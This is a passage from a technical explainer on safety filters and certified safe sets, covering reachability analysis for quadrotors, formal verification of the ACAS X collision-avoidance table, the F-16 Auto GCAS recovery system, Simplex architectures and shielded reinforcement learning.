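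The check uses the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the force at the current state lies within the assumed bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter applies the safe policy, even deep inside the certified set. This can help even when the certificate for the full set is false. For example, if there is ice in the last 3 m before the wall, the certificate for stopping at the wall is false, but a certificate for stopping 3 m short of it may still be true. Fisac and colleagues prove more generally that if the disturbance bound is correct at every state where $V$ equals some non-negative number $a$, the safe policy can keep the system in the region where $V \ge a$, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

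In the third experiment, a fan on the ground began blowing at a lighter quadrotor after about 45 seconds of flight. The airflow was stronger closer to the floor, and the certified set had been computed without the fan, assuming a disturbance of up to 2 m/s². The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check. When the check was on, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

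The check gives a weaker guarantee than the successful flight suggests. It covers only the current state, but applying the theorem requires the probability that the bound holds along an entire level of $V$, which took too much computation to calculate during flight. The 95% range also applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound fails somewhere on the boundary can be much greater than 5%. The flights took place in a laboratory with a motion-capture system that reported the quadrotor's state, and the safety model had only two state variables.

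### Recomputing the set during operation

Faster hardware has since removed much of the delay between measuring a new disturbance and using a new certified set. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) use one workstation's graphics processor to solve the equation 74 to 147 times a second for a two-variable system, 112 times a second for a three-variable pursuit problem, and 61 times a second for a four-variable problem with about a million grid points. Earlier robotics work typically took minutes or hours to compute each set, then used it unchanged for the whole mission. Weekly and Bayen argue that such a set goes out of date when the wind or the obstacles change.

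With a solver like this, the quadrotor's two-second wait would shrink to about a hundredth of a second. The overconfident update would also have arrived sooner, but it would still have been wrong, because the error was in the disturbance bound and not in the solution of the equation. A faster solver helps only if the disturbance estimate is right or the bound has enough slack, and the grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

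To avoid computing $V$ on a grid, researchers train neural networks to approximate it. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) report accurate value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a filter for small racing cars that uses more than 16,000 sensor inputs. The filter worked on unfamiliar tracks without further training and avoided collisions in real time on a physical car.

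A network that is accurate on average can still give a positive value to a doomed state, particularly near the boundary, where a small error is enough. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a partial solution by Lin and Bansal, who replace the boundary $V \ge 0$ with a stricter one, $V \ge \delta$. They use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns results on a sample of test cases into a bound for new cases. For the vehicle, this might mean trusting only states where the network predicts at least half a metre to spare. This certificate holds with high probability over a limited period, whereas the braking formula covers every state in $W^*$ for ever.

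## Aircraft regions proved safe and compared with ACAS X

A Hamilton–Jacobi solver computes a certified set for fixed numbers, such as a braking limit of 5 m/s². When the motion is simple enough, engineers can derive the set as a formula with the limits left as symbols, and a computer can check the proof. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory did this for encounters between two aircraft. They then used the formula to look for mistakes in ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing for airliners.

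ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which the FAA began to develop in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tell the pilot by voice and display how fast to climb or descend. They are a last resort for conflicts that pilots and air traffic controllers have missed.

Regulators now accept ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a change to the international standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, made it an additional way to meet the requirement for collision-avoidance equipment. A European Union (2025) regulation published in February accepts either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. According to FlightGlobal, it took effect on 10 March and covers aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or may carry more than 19 passengers. However, according to an undated FAA presentation, the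 agency stopped taking new applications for TCAS equipment in March 2022 but had not yet certified any equipment under the ACAS X standard.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X issues instructions called *advisories*, which concern only vertical speed. They include mild ones, such as "Do not climb", and stronger ones, such as "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", which the system can strengthen to 2,500. There are 16 such advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

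ACAS X chooses among them by looking up scores in a large table. The developers computed the table from a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and each event has a numerical value. A near collision has a large negative value, and issuing an advisory has a small negative value because pilots come to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. The developers worked backwards from the end of an encounter to compute the score of each advisory in each state, which is the expected total of these values. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored states, adjusts the scores for factors such as closeness to the ground, and picks the advisory with the best score.

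The resulting policy is optimal for the values and probabilities in the model. This does not guarantee that any particular advisory is safe, because the optimisation can accept a little more risk to reduce interruptions.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues set out to check the ACAS X table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, direction and previous advisory. From each combination, the encounter can continue in infinitely many ways, because a pilot may react at once or take three seconds, and may pull up hard or gently. Following every possible flight from every entry is infeasible, so the researchers derived a formula for each advisory that describes the states in which it is safe. Checking an entry then takes only a little arithmetic.

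### The region in which an advisory is safe

The failure set is the set of states that count as a *near mid-air collision*, where two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 and 30 metres). These limits form a volume shaped like a hockey puck around the aircraft that carries ACAS X, called the *ownship*. The other aircraft, the *intruder*, must stay outside this volume.

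In the model, both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and at constant horizontal speed. The intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed. The ownship's pilot may change vertical speed, and complies with an advisory after a limited delay. ACAS X's designers allowed five seconds for a first advisory, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, and three seconds for a strengthened one, with at least a third of gravity.

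Straight flight reduces the problem from three dimensions to two. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves along a line. If the line passes more than 500 feet to one side, the aircraft cannot collide. If it passes 300 feet to one side, the part of the line inside the puck extends 400 feet either side of its midpoint, since $\sqrt{500^2-300^2}=400$. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on one with a puck of radius 400 feet.

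Let $r$ be the horizontal distance to the intruder, $h$ the intruder's height above the ownship, and $r_v$ the closing speed. Let $v$ be the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. Suppose ACAS X issues a climb advisory with target $v_{\text{lo}}$, also relative to the intruder, and the pilot responds at once with an acceleration of at least $a_{\text{lo}}$. If $v$ is below the target, the least height that the ownship can have gained after $t$ seconds is

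$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{lo}}t^2 & \text{until it reaches the target speed,}\\[4pt] v_{\text{lo}}t - \dfrac{(v_{\text{lo}}-v)^2}{2a_{\text{lo}}} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

The path is a parabola followed by a straight line. The advisory is safe if

$$\forall t \ge 0: \quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \;\;\text{or}\;\; h_n(t) - h > 100.$$

The formula requires the intruder to be beside or below the puck at every moment. A pilot who climbs harder than the advisory requires only gets further above the intruder, so the formula covers every response that complies. An intruder on a collision course well above the ownship doesn't satisfy the formula, however far above it is, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb.

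In one example, two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second. ACAS X issues an advisory for the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity to reach that rate, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,900 feet away.

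A delay in the pilot's response greatly increases the required distance, because the formula has to allow for anything the pilot might do during the delay, including starting a descent. If the delay lasts three seconds and the ownship accelerates downward at up to a third of gravity, it can be 48 feet lower and sinking at 32 feet per second when the pilot begins to comply. Getting 100 feet above the intruder then takes until 17 seconds after the advisory, and the required distance grows to about 14,100 feet.

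### Proving the formula

An encounter is a *hybrid system*, one that combines sudden decisions with continuous motion. Jeannin and colleagues described it in a logic made for such systems and proved their theorems with KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, computer programs that check each step of a proof. The statement has the form

$$P \rightarrow [\alpha]\,\big(|r| > 500 \;\text{or}\; |h| > 100\big),$$

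which means that if the conditions $P$ hold at the start, no run of the encounter $\alpha$ ever leads to a near collision. $P$ includes the condition that the initial advisory is safe.

The encounter $\alpha$ is a loop. ACAS X either keeps the present advisory or issues a new one whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft fly for any length of time according to $\dot r = -r_v$, $\dot h = -v$ and $\dot v = a$.

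The safe region is the loop's invariant, meaning the state stays inside it while the pilot complies. The braking vehicle needed only one action that kept it in the set, but here every compliant action must keep the state in the region, so the pilot's choice of how to comply counts as a disturbance.

The formula above contains "for all $t$", which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate billions of times. The researchers therefore wrote a second version without $t$, a set of inequalities describing the region's boundary. They derived it by hand, following the corners and edges of the puck along the path, and proved the two versions equivalent. Existing algorithms can in principle remove the "for all" automatically, but not in reasonable time for a formula of this size.

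### Advisories that a later one can correct

When the researchers showed their first results to the ACAS X developers, the developers objected that the test was too strict. An advisory passes only if the pilot could follow it forever and remain safe. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens or reverses it a few seconds later if the danger grows. Many of these mild advisories failed the test even though the system would have corrected them in time.

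*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) introduced a weaker condition, calling an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. A safeable state is like that of a vehicle that can still brake in time.

To test an upward advisory, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest paths the ownship could take before the next advisory takes effect. This requires lower limits on the pilot's response and also upper limits, which are typically an acceleration of half of gravity and a vertical speed of 10,000 feet per minute. The advisory passes if either the strongest available climb advisory would then keep the ownship above the intruder even on the lowest path, or the strongest available descent advisory would keep it below the intruder even on the highest path.

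The test still rejects some states that ACAS X could resolve, because it fixes the follow-up at the start. ACAS X can choose between climbing and descending later, based on the ownship's height at that point.

A theorem about a sequence of advisories can also be vacuously true. If no advisory passes the test when the current one expires, the modelled encounter stops before any later collision can occur. The safeable condition is meant to rule this out by requiring a safe follow-up. Jeannin and colleagues proved that advisories meeting this condition prevent near collisions, but had not yet formally proved that the system always has another such advisory to issue.

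### Checking 648 billion table entries

The 2015 comparison covered every entry in run 13, then the current version of the table. An entry was a counterexample if its advisory failed the safety test while some other advisory passed. With a three-second pilot delay, 15.2 billion entries (2.3%) were counterexamples. With no delay, 2.4% were.

The remaining 97.7% overstates how often the table's advice was safe, because it includes entries for which no advisory passed. The 2016 paper counted these separately in the same strict test of the roughly 196 billion entries where no advisory was already in force. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, between 10.4 and 13.5 billion had no advisory that passed, and about 15 billion, nearly 8%, were counterexamples. These shares are not accident rates, because the table's entries are packed more densely at close range and most of the situations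 they describe seldom occur in real traffic.

In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead of the ownship and 1,200 feet above it, and the two aircraft close horizontally at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate, so they reach the same height after 12 seconds, when they are still more than 1,800 feet apart. Without intervention, the ownship is over 700 feet higher by the time they are within 500 feet horizontally, so they miss each other comfortably.

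The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off about 155 feet above the starting height. The intruder continues its descent and enters the puck 19 seconds after the advisory. When the aircraft meet, they are only 67 feet apart vertically. Unless a later advisory corrects it, this one turns a safe crossing into a near collision.

The researchers and developers traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table. The developers had already found a similar case in their own simulations, and they began to improve that part of the system. Other counterexamples went into a collection of stress tests. When the developers ran such encounters through the full system, it resolved many of them with later advisories.

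The safeable test removed most of these false alarms. Across all 648 billion entries, it left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14% of the total. In one of them, both aircraft are descending, the ownship at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 300 feet above it, at 3,000. The table's advisory is to keep descending. The strongest descent advisory is only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship, and by the time a second advisory could take effect, none can prevent a near collision. If ACAS X had advised a climb at the start, the aircraft would have passed safely.

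The count varies widely with the assumptions about the pilot. The lowest and highest counts both use a delay of five seconds before the pilot follows the first advisory and seven before the second. The lowest count assumes that the pilot hardly accelerates during the delay and then accelerates exactly as required. The highest allows up to half the acceleration of gravity during the delay and somewhat more than the required acceleration afterwards.

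A longer delay can reduce the number of counterexamples. With almost no stray acceleration, the count fell from 266 million for an immediate response to 32 million for the longest delays, while the number of entries with no safeable advisory rose by about 600 million. An entry is a counterexample only if a different advisory would be safeable, so a low count alone is not evidence of a good table.

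Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification of ACAS X. They checked only the stored entries, but the real system interpolates between them, and in the middle of a cell it can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of the cell's corners. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight.

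### An audit instead of a filter

In this comparison, engineers on the ground use the certified regions to find where the existing policy might be wrong. Unlike the quadrotor's safety filter, the regions do not restrict any flight.

This changes the consequences of errors. If an auditor's set is too small, engineers spend time on false alarms, which was the developers' complaint about the first test. An audit with too large a set misses a flaw that was already in the policy, although people may stop looking for flaws after a clean result.

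An audit also works for states outside the certified set. Two aircraft flying head-on at the same height may already be too close for any advisory to keep them apart. A filter that permits only certified advisories would offer none in such a state, but the pilot still needs the best available advice, which the table provides.

The researchers discussed three ways to use the regions in ACAS X. The developers could give uncertified advisories a prohibitive score when they compute the table. They could use the regions as a safety filter that checks the final advisory in flight and replaces it if another one is provably safe. Or they could add the regions to the adjustments that ACAS X already makes in flight. The safety filter has the strongest theoretical guarantee, provided the assumptions hold, but it needs an extra component.

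Because the limits in the formula are symbols, engineers can reuse the regions on a new version of the table without a new proof. The counts apply only to run 13, which the developers later revised, and not to the equipment that regulators accept today.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The model's weakest assumption is that the intruder flies straight, since an alarmed pilot may well climb or turn, possibly in the wrong direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game in which each aircraft makes its own decisions. It proves that the ownship has a winning strategy, meaning that it can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within stated limits.

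In their vertical model, the intruder can change its acceleration at any time, up to $c$ in either direction. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship has to allow for the worst-case acceleration. For a climb advisory, the winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at $a_{\text{lo}} + c$ until the ownship reaches the required speed relative to the intruder, and then at $c$. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at $c$, the ownship's initial upward acceleration relative to it is still $a_{\text{lo}}$. The relative motion is then the same as in the earlier encounter, so the earlier formula for the region still applies.

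The ownship must be able to produce that acceleration. If its limit is half of gravity and $a_{\text{lo}}$ is a quarter of gravity, the theorem covers intruders that accelerate at up to a quarter of gravity. No strategy can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

In the horizontal model, the intruder can change the closing speed to anything between zero and a maximum, but cannot turn around and chase. The region must be safe for every closing speed in that range, which makes it smaller. In the earlier example of two level aircraft, assuming an immediate response, raising the maximum closing speed from 800 to 1,000 feet per second increases the required distance from about 4,900 to 6,100 feet.

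The theorem allows the intruder this freedom, but its guarantee depends more on the ownship's pilot. Every compliant response was safe in the 2016 theorem, whereas the game only guarantees that a safe response exists, and the pilot has to find it. A pilot who pulls up at a quarter of gravity, as the FAA assumes, is not following the winning strategy if the intruder is accelerating upwards too. Engineers could keep the FAA's assumption by using a smaller $a_{\text{lo}}$ in the formula, but this would shrink the region.

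Cleaveland and colleagues also extended the safeable condition to an intruder that manoeuvres vertically. KeYmaera X takes about 23 minutes to check the proof, compared with 18 seconds for the basic model, in which the intruder flies straight. They left horizontal manoeuvres in the safeable model to future work and did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table.

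## F-16 recovery manoeuvres as certificates

The boundary of the safe region for a fighter jet diving towards a ridge depends on the shape of the ground as well as on the jet's speed, height, bank and dive angle. Nobody has a formula for this boundary like the ones for ACAS X. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) doesn't need one because it tests only the aircraft's current state. It continually simulates a fixed recovery manoeuvre from that state and compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

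Auto GCAS guards against *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, an accident of this kind in 2001 killed a test pilot and a photographer in an F-16 that did not have the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a recovery in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the turn became a dive. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, watching from another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

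### The last moment to recover

The F-16 always recovers the same way, by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g. Suppose it dives at 60 degrees and 200 m/s over flat ground and needs one second to roll upright. It loses about 170 m during the roll. About 1 g of the pull offsets gravity, which leaves 40 m/s² to bend the flight path. The aircraft therefore follows an arc with a radius of $200^2/40 = 1000$ m and loses another $1000(1-\cos 60°) = 500$ m before it is level. By this rough calculation, the recovery has to begin at least 670 m above the ground.

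Starting the recovery earlier would be safer, but it would interfere with fighter pilots, who dive and fly low on purpose. The developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues admit that this ranking looks odd for a collision avoidance system, but they consider it critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false *fly-up*, an automatic recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

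In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached their own comfort limit. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example dive, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 260 m of height, so the system should act between 930 and 670 m. The safety margins for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path must fit within those 260 m. For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller margins, which gives less protection.

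Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the angle between the wings and the airflow is too large. It must also stay inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt any recovery. These exceptions leave the pilot in control without a certificate, whereas a strict whitelist would forbid such states. The designers had little choice, because an aircraft has to descend below its recovery height to land.

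### A set without a stored boundary

Hobbs and colleagues use the term *run-time assurance* for all safety filters, whether the controller being checked is a neural network or, as in the F-16, a human pilot. *Explicit* methods store the certified set, for example as a barrier function or a grid of values, while *implicit* methods store only a backup policy and a test.

Let $C$ be the constraint set, and let $B$ be a small set inside it that is known to be invariant under the backup policy. Let $\phi_b(t;x)$ be the state that the system reaches after following the backup policy for $t$ seconds from state $x$. The implicit set is

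$$W_b = \{x : \phi_b(t;x) \in C \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi_b(T;x) \in B\}.$$

A state belongs to $W_b$ if the simulated backup path from it violates no constraint and ends in $B$, and this path is the certificate. Yun and colleagues define a safe set of the same form, with a learned backup policy.

At runtime, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated path passes the test, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy from the current state, which passed the same test one step earlier. This method never requires computing the boundary of $W_b$.

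The condition on the end of the path matters because a path that stays clear of the ground for ten seconds may hit it in the eleventh. For a car, $B$ can consist of parked positions. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so designers use circular holding patterns. For spacecraft, they use orbits that avoid the other craft without any thrust. Auto GCAS has a weaker requirement, because it returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain ahead. If the pilot is still unconscious when the aircraft approaches the next hill, the system has to recover it again.

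The backup policy limits the size of $W_b$. In the example dive, a 7 g pull would need only about 510 m of height, so an aircraft at 600 m could still avoid the ground, but its state is outside the set for the 5 g manoeuvre. Likewise, a pilot in a narrow valley may be able to turn away from a slope that is too steep to climb over.

Adding manoeuvres enlarges the safe set, because a state belongs to it if at least one manoeuvre works from there. A related system that prevents collisions between fighters checks nine manoeuvres, and experimental ground-avoidance systems for small drones and cargo aircraft check three or more. Such a system can wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then fly it. The F-16's designers settled for a single manoeuvre that they could verify in advance and that pilots already knew from training.

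As with the braking vehicle, a longer simulation or a larger $B$ also enlarges the set. But prediction errors grow along a longer path, and computing a large $B$ is intractable for complicated systems. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points on the path. At 200 m/s, checks every tenth of a second are 20 m apart, so the designer needs a margin for terrain or obstacles that might rise between them.

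In return, a new obstacle requires only an updated map, while a Hamilton–Jacobi solver would have to recompute the whole set. The backup policy can even be an untrusted neural network, provided that a reliable monitor checks each recovery path it proposes and the system keeps the last path that passed. If the network's next proposal fails the check, the system follows the saved path to $B$. This method is similar to a predictive safety filter and, like one, depends on an accurate model. If there are disturbances, the monitor has to check every path they could produce.

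### The record in service

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and recorded no failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. These tests ended in autumn 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, says it was introduced on the F-16 in 2014, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says installation began in 2013. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it.

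AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, gives the highest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

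Many F-16s still lack the system. Taiwan lost an F-16 at sea in January 2026 and then pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation. Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (2026) reported that the new flight software reached testing in July. In December, the Israeli news site Walla (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin would supply the system for Israel's F-16s.

The saves are good evidence that the system is useful, but much weaker evidence for a guarantee, which covers every state in the set. A count of saves leaves out any protected aircraft that crashed anyway, and those crashes are the cases that would reveal a wrongly certified state. The test flights are more informative because the number of attempts is known. If the 1,670 fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly one in 560. Developers of commercial aircraft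 have to deal with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating such a rate by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

Tests also cover only the conditions that testers choose, so they can miss an error in the map of a valley where no test aircraft flew. In 2016, six years after the test campaign, the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

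### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is a *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the design in 1995 for industrial computer systems. In 1998 Danbing Seto, Sha and others presented it as a way to upgrade a control system while it is running. Engineers often hesitate to replace a working controller with a better one that might have bugs. With Simplex, they install the new controller and keep the old one on standby. The monitor lets the new controller act as long as the old one could still recover the system, and switches back before recovery becomes impossible.

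The safety argument then concerns only the monitor, the switch and the old controller, so engineers don't have to repeat it whenever they change the new one. But the extra parts can fail too, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding them where a simple controller could do the whole job. ASTM International published a standard for this design in unmanned aircraft in 2017. A 2021 revision also allows filters that adjust commands gradually instead of switching.

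### Gaussian processes and a fixed backup policy

In reinforcement learning, the untrusted controller is a policy that changes throughout training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the F-16's test to such a policy. The shield predicts the path that would follow from one action by the learned policy and then $N$ steps of the backup policy. It allows the action if the path stays within the constraints and ends in a known invariant set.

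The agent does not learn the backup policy, which is a linear controller,

$$u = u_{\text{eq}} - K(x - x_{\text{eq}}),$$

that pushes the system back towards a resting point $x_{\text{eq}}$ more strongly the further away it is. The designer must supply this controller and an invariant set around the resting point. The agent learns the model that connects the rest of the state space to this set. It uses Gaussian processes, the statistical method with which the quadrotor estimated the unknown force on it.

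A Gaussian process predicts the next state as an average $\mu$ with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the uncertainty in each direction. The shield feeds each prediction into the next one and obtains a chain of ellipsoids,

$$E_t = \{x : (x-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (x-\mu_t) \le z^2\},$$

where a larger $z$ makes the ellipsoid more likely to contain the true state. Every ellipsoid has to lie inside the constraint set, and the last one inside the invariant set. In regions where the agent has little experience, the ellipsoids are wide and the test fails, so the backup policy takes over. More data shrinks them, and the certified set grows even though the backup policy stays the same.

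Because the backup policy is linear, a computer can calculate the ellipsoids directly. The alternative is to simulate random paths, but for every action a shield would need about 46,000 paths without a violation to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.01%.

The guarantee adds up the risk tolerated at each step, so with 0.01% per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of no violation. This requires well-calibrated Gaussian processes and true uncertainties that are close to normal. The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated probability. Goodall and Belardinelli take $z$ from the normal distribution for a single variable, which gives 3.7 for a risk of 0.01%. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size misses the true state about 0.8% of the time, and $z$ would have to be about 4.85 to reduce this to 0.01%. A state outside the ellipsoid does not necessarily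 break a constraint, so the actual failure rate can be much lower than 0.8%, but the proof does not establish the stated 0.01%.

The learned policy trains without a shield inside the Gaussian-process model, where crashes do no harm, and acts on the real system only with the shield. This reduces a problem that Fisac and colleagues had with their quadrotor, whose filter overrode mistakes that the algorithm needed to learn from.

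Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles, with five training runs each. The shielded agent violated constraints early in training, because the Gaussian processes were still badly calibrated, but by the end it violated none in any task. On a real machine the early violations would be crashes, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to protect a system while it learns.

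The results from three of the tasks show what safety cost:

| Task | Shielded agent: reward | Shielded agent: safety | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88% |
| Pass a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 | 100% | 171.0 | 81% |

PPO-Lagrangian is a standard method that penalises expected violations and uses no certified set. On the obstacle task, it collected more reward than the shielded agent but was never safe. On the pole task, the shield reduced the reward by more than four-fifths. Two older shields were also perfectly safe on that task and collected more reward than the new one (43.2 and 65.1), but they had an exact model and an environment without noise.

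The tenth task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for every step it stays healthy and more for moving forward. The shield intervened at every step. The robot scored exactly 1,000, the maximum bonus for staying healthy over 1,000 steps, and gained nothing from forward movement. Its backup policy was designed to hold it near one posture, and hopping requires leaving that posture. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that such robots may need richer or learned backup policies that stabilise them over larger regions.

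### Learning the backup policy

In a second paper, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli train the main policy to collect reward and, alongside it, train the backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. In training, the backup policy's penalty is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, so a crash in a hundred steps counts as much as one in the next step.

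The shield allows an action if taking it and following the backup policy from then on keeps the risk of a violation below a threshold. The certificate is a probability, and there is no separate invariant set. As the backup policy improves, the risk falls and more actions pass the test. The guarantee requires a backup policy that is good enough from every starting state, though not necessarily the best possible one. The thresholds for all steps must also add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts.

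The safety rule can concern a sequence of events. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, one rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent cannot tell from the submarine's current position how long ago it picked up the diver, so it also needs some record of the past. In small simulated worlds, the method adds this record to the state, much as the delivery drone had to record which points it had visited. In *Seaquest*, a learned world model summarises the history instead.

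How far anyone can trust the risk estimate depends on where it comes from. RECREG has three versions:

- If the designer knows the probability of every transition between states, a computer calculates the risk exactly, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- If the probabilities are unknown, the agent estimates them by counting what happens after each action. The guarantee then holds only after enough visits to every combination of state and action, including the dangerous ones.
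- The agent can also learn the risk directly, without a model. In this case the guarantee applies once learning has converged.

All three assume that a dangerous action leads to a failure within some fixed number of steps, as when a car that can no longer brake in time soon hits the wall.

RECREG also trains the main policy to stop proposing forbidden actions. Whenever the shield rejects an action, the learning algorithm assigns it a value of zero, the lowest possible if rewards are never negative. An earlier method, Recovery RL, trains the main policy as if the system had carried out the rejected action, so the policy can keep proposing it indefinitely.

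Goodall and Belardinelli tested the versions without known probabilities on small simulated worlds, with ten training runs each. The agents reached the required safety level in almost all of them and fell short mainly in the larger ones, where some situations rarely occur. The version with known probabilities exceeded the requirement on three of four tasks. On the fourth, it reached 95.1% when 96% was required, a shortfall within the margin of error.

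In *Seaquest*, the agent sees only the screen and cannot count visits to every state, so it relies on the world model for its risk estimates too. RECREG scored higher than the other safety methods and rarely broke the rules. One of the two rules was an easy test because it mostly described good play, and an agent with no safety method seldom broke it either. The agent trained its backup policy in the same world model it used to estimate risk, so a mistake in that model can both produce a bad recovery and prevent the shield from detecting it. The F-16's testers, by contrast, had flown their recovery 1,670 times in a real aircraft.

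## Shields for learners in finite worlds

The F-16's computer tests one state at a time because nobody can list every state an aircraft might be in. But a board game, a warehouse grid or a simplified model of a larger machine may have few enough states to list. A computer can then find the largest certified set exactly. It starts with every state that is not a failure and repeatedly deletes states from which no action guarantees that the system stays in the set, until none remain to delete. In reinforcement learning, *shield* originally meant a safety filter built this way.

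### The deletion algorithm

Let $S$ be the set of all states and $F$ the failure set. The computer starts with $W_0 = S \setminus F$ and repeats

$$W_{i+1} = \{x \in W_i : \exists u \;\; \forall d: \; f(x,u,d) \in W_i\}.$$

Each pass keeps a state only if some action is certain to lead to a state that is still on the list. The computer stops when a pass deletes nothing. This must happen eventually, because every earlier pass deletes at least one of finitely many states.

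The states that remain form a controlled invariant set, since each has an action that keeps the system among them. This is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failures. If $C$ is any such set, all of its states are on the list at the start, and each has an action that is certain to keep the system in $C$, so no pass deletes a state of $C$.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 1 to 6, and position 6 is a stairwell. Its two actions are "forward" and "back", and going back from 1 leaves it at 1. At 5 the floor is so steep that the robot slides into the stairwell whichever action it takes, so the first pass deletes 5. On the second pass, going forward from 4 leads to 5, which is no longer on the list, but going back leads to 3, so 4 stays. No other position is deleted, and the certified set is $\{1,2,3,4\}$. The shield allows both actions at 1, 2 and 3, but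 only "back" at 4.

If the floor at 4 were also too steep, so that both actions there led to 5, the second pass would delete 4 as well. The Hamilton–Jacobi calculation for the braking vehicle spread the effect of the wall outwards in the same way, but it stored a margin for each state, whereas this algorithm stores only a yes or a no.

### When the safe action can slip

Now suppose the floor at 4 is wet. Going back still usually takes the robot to 3, but with probability 0.01 it slips to 5 and falls.

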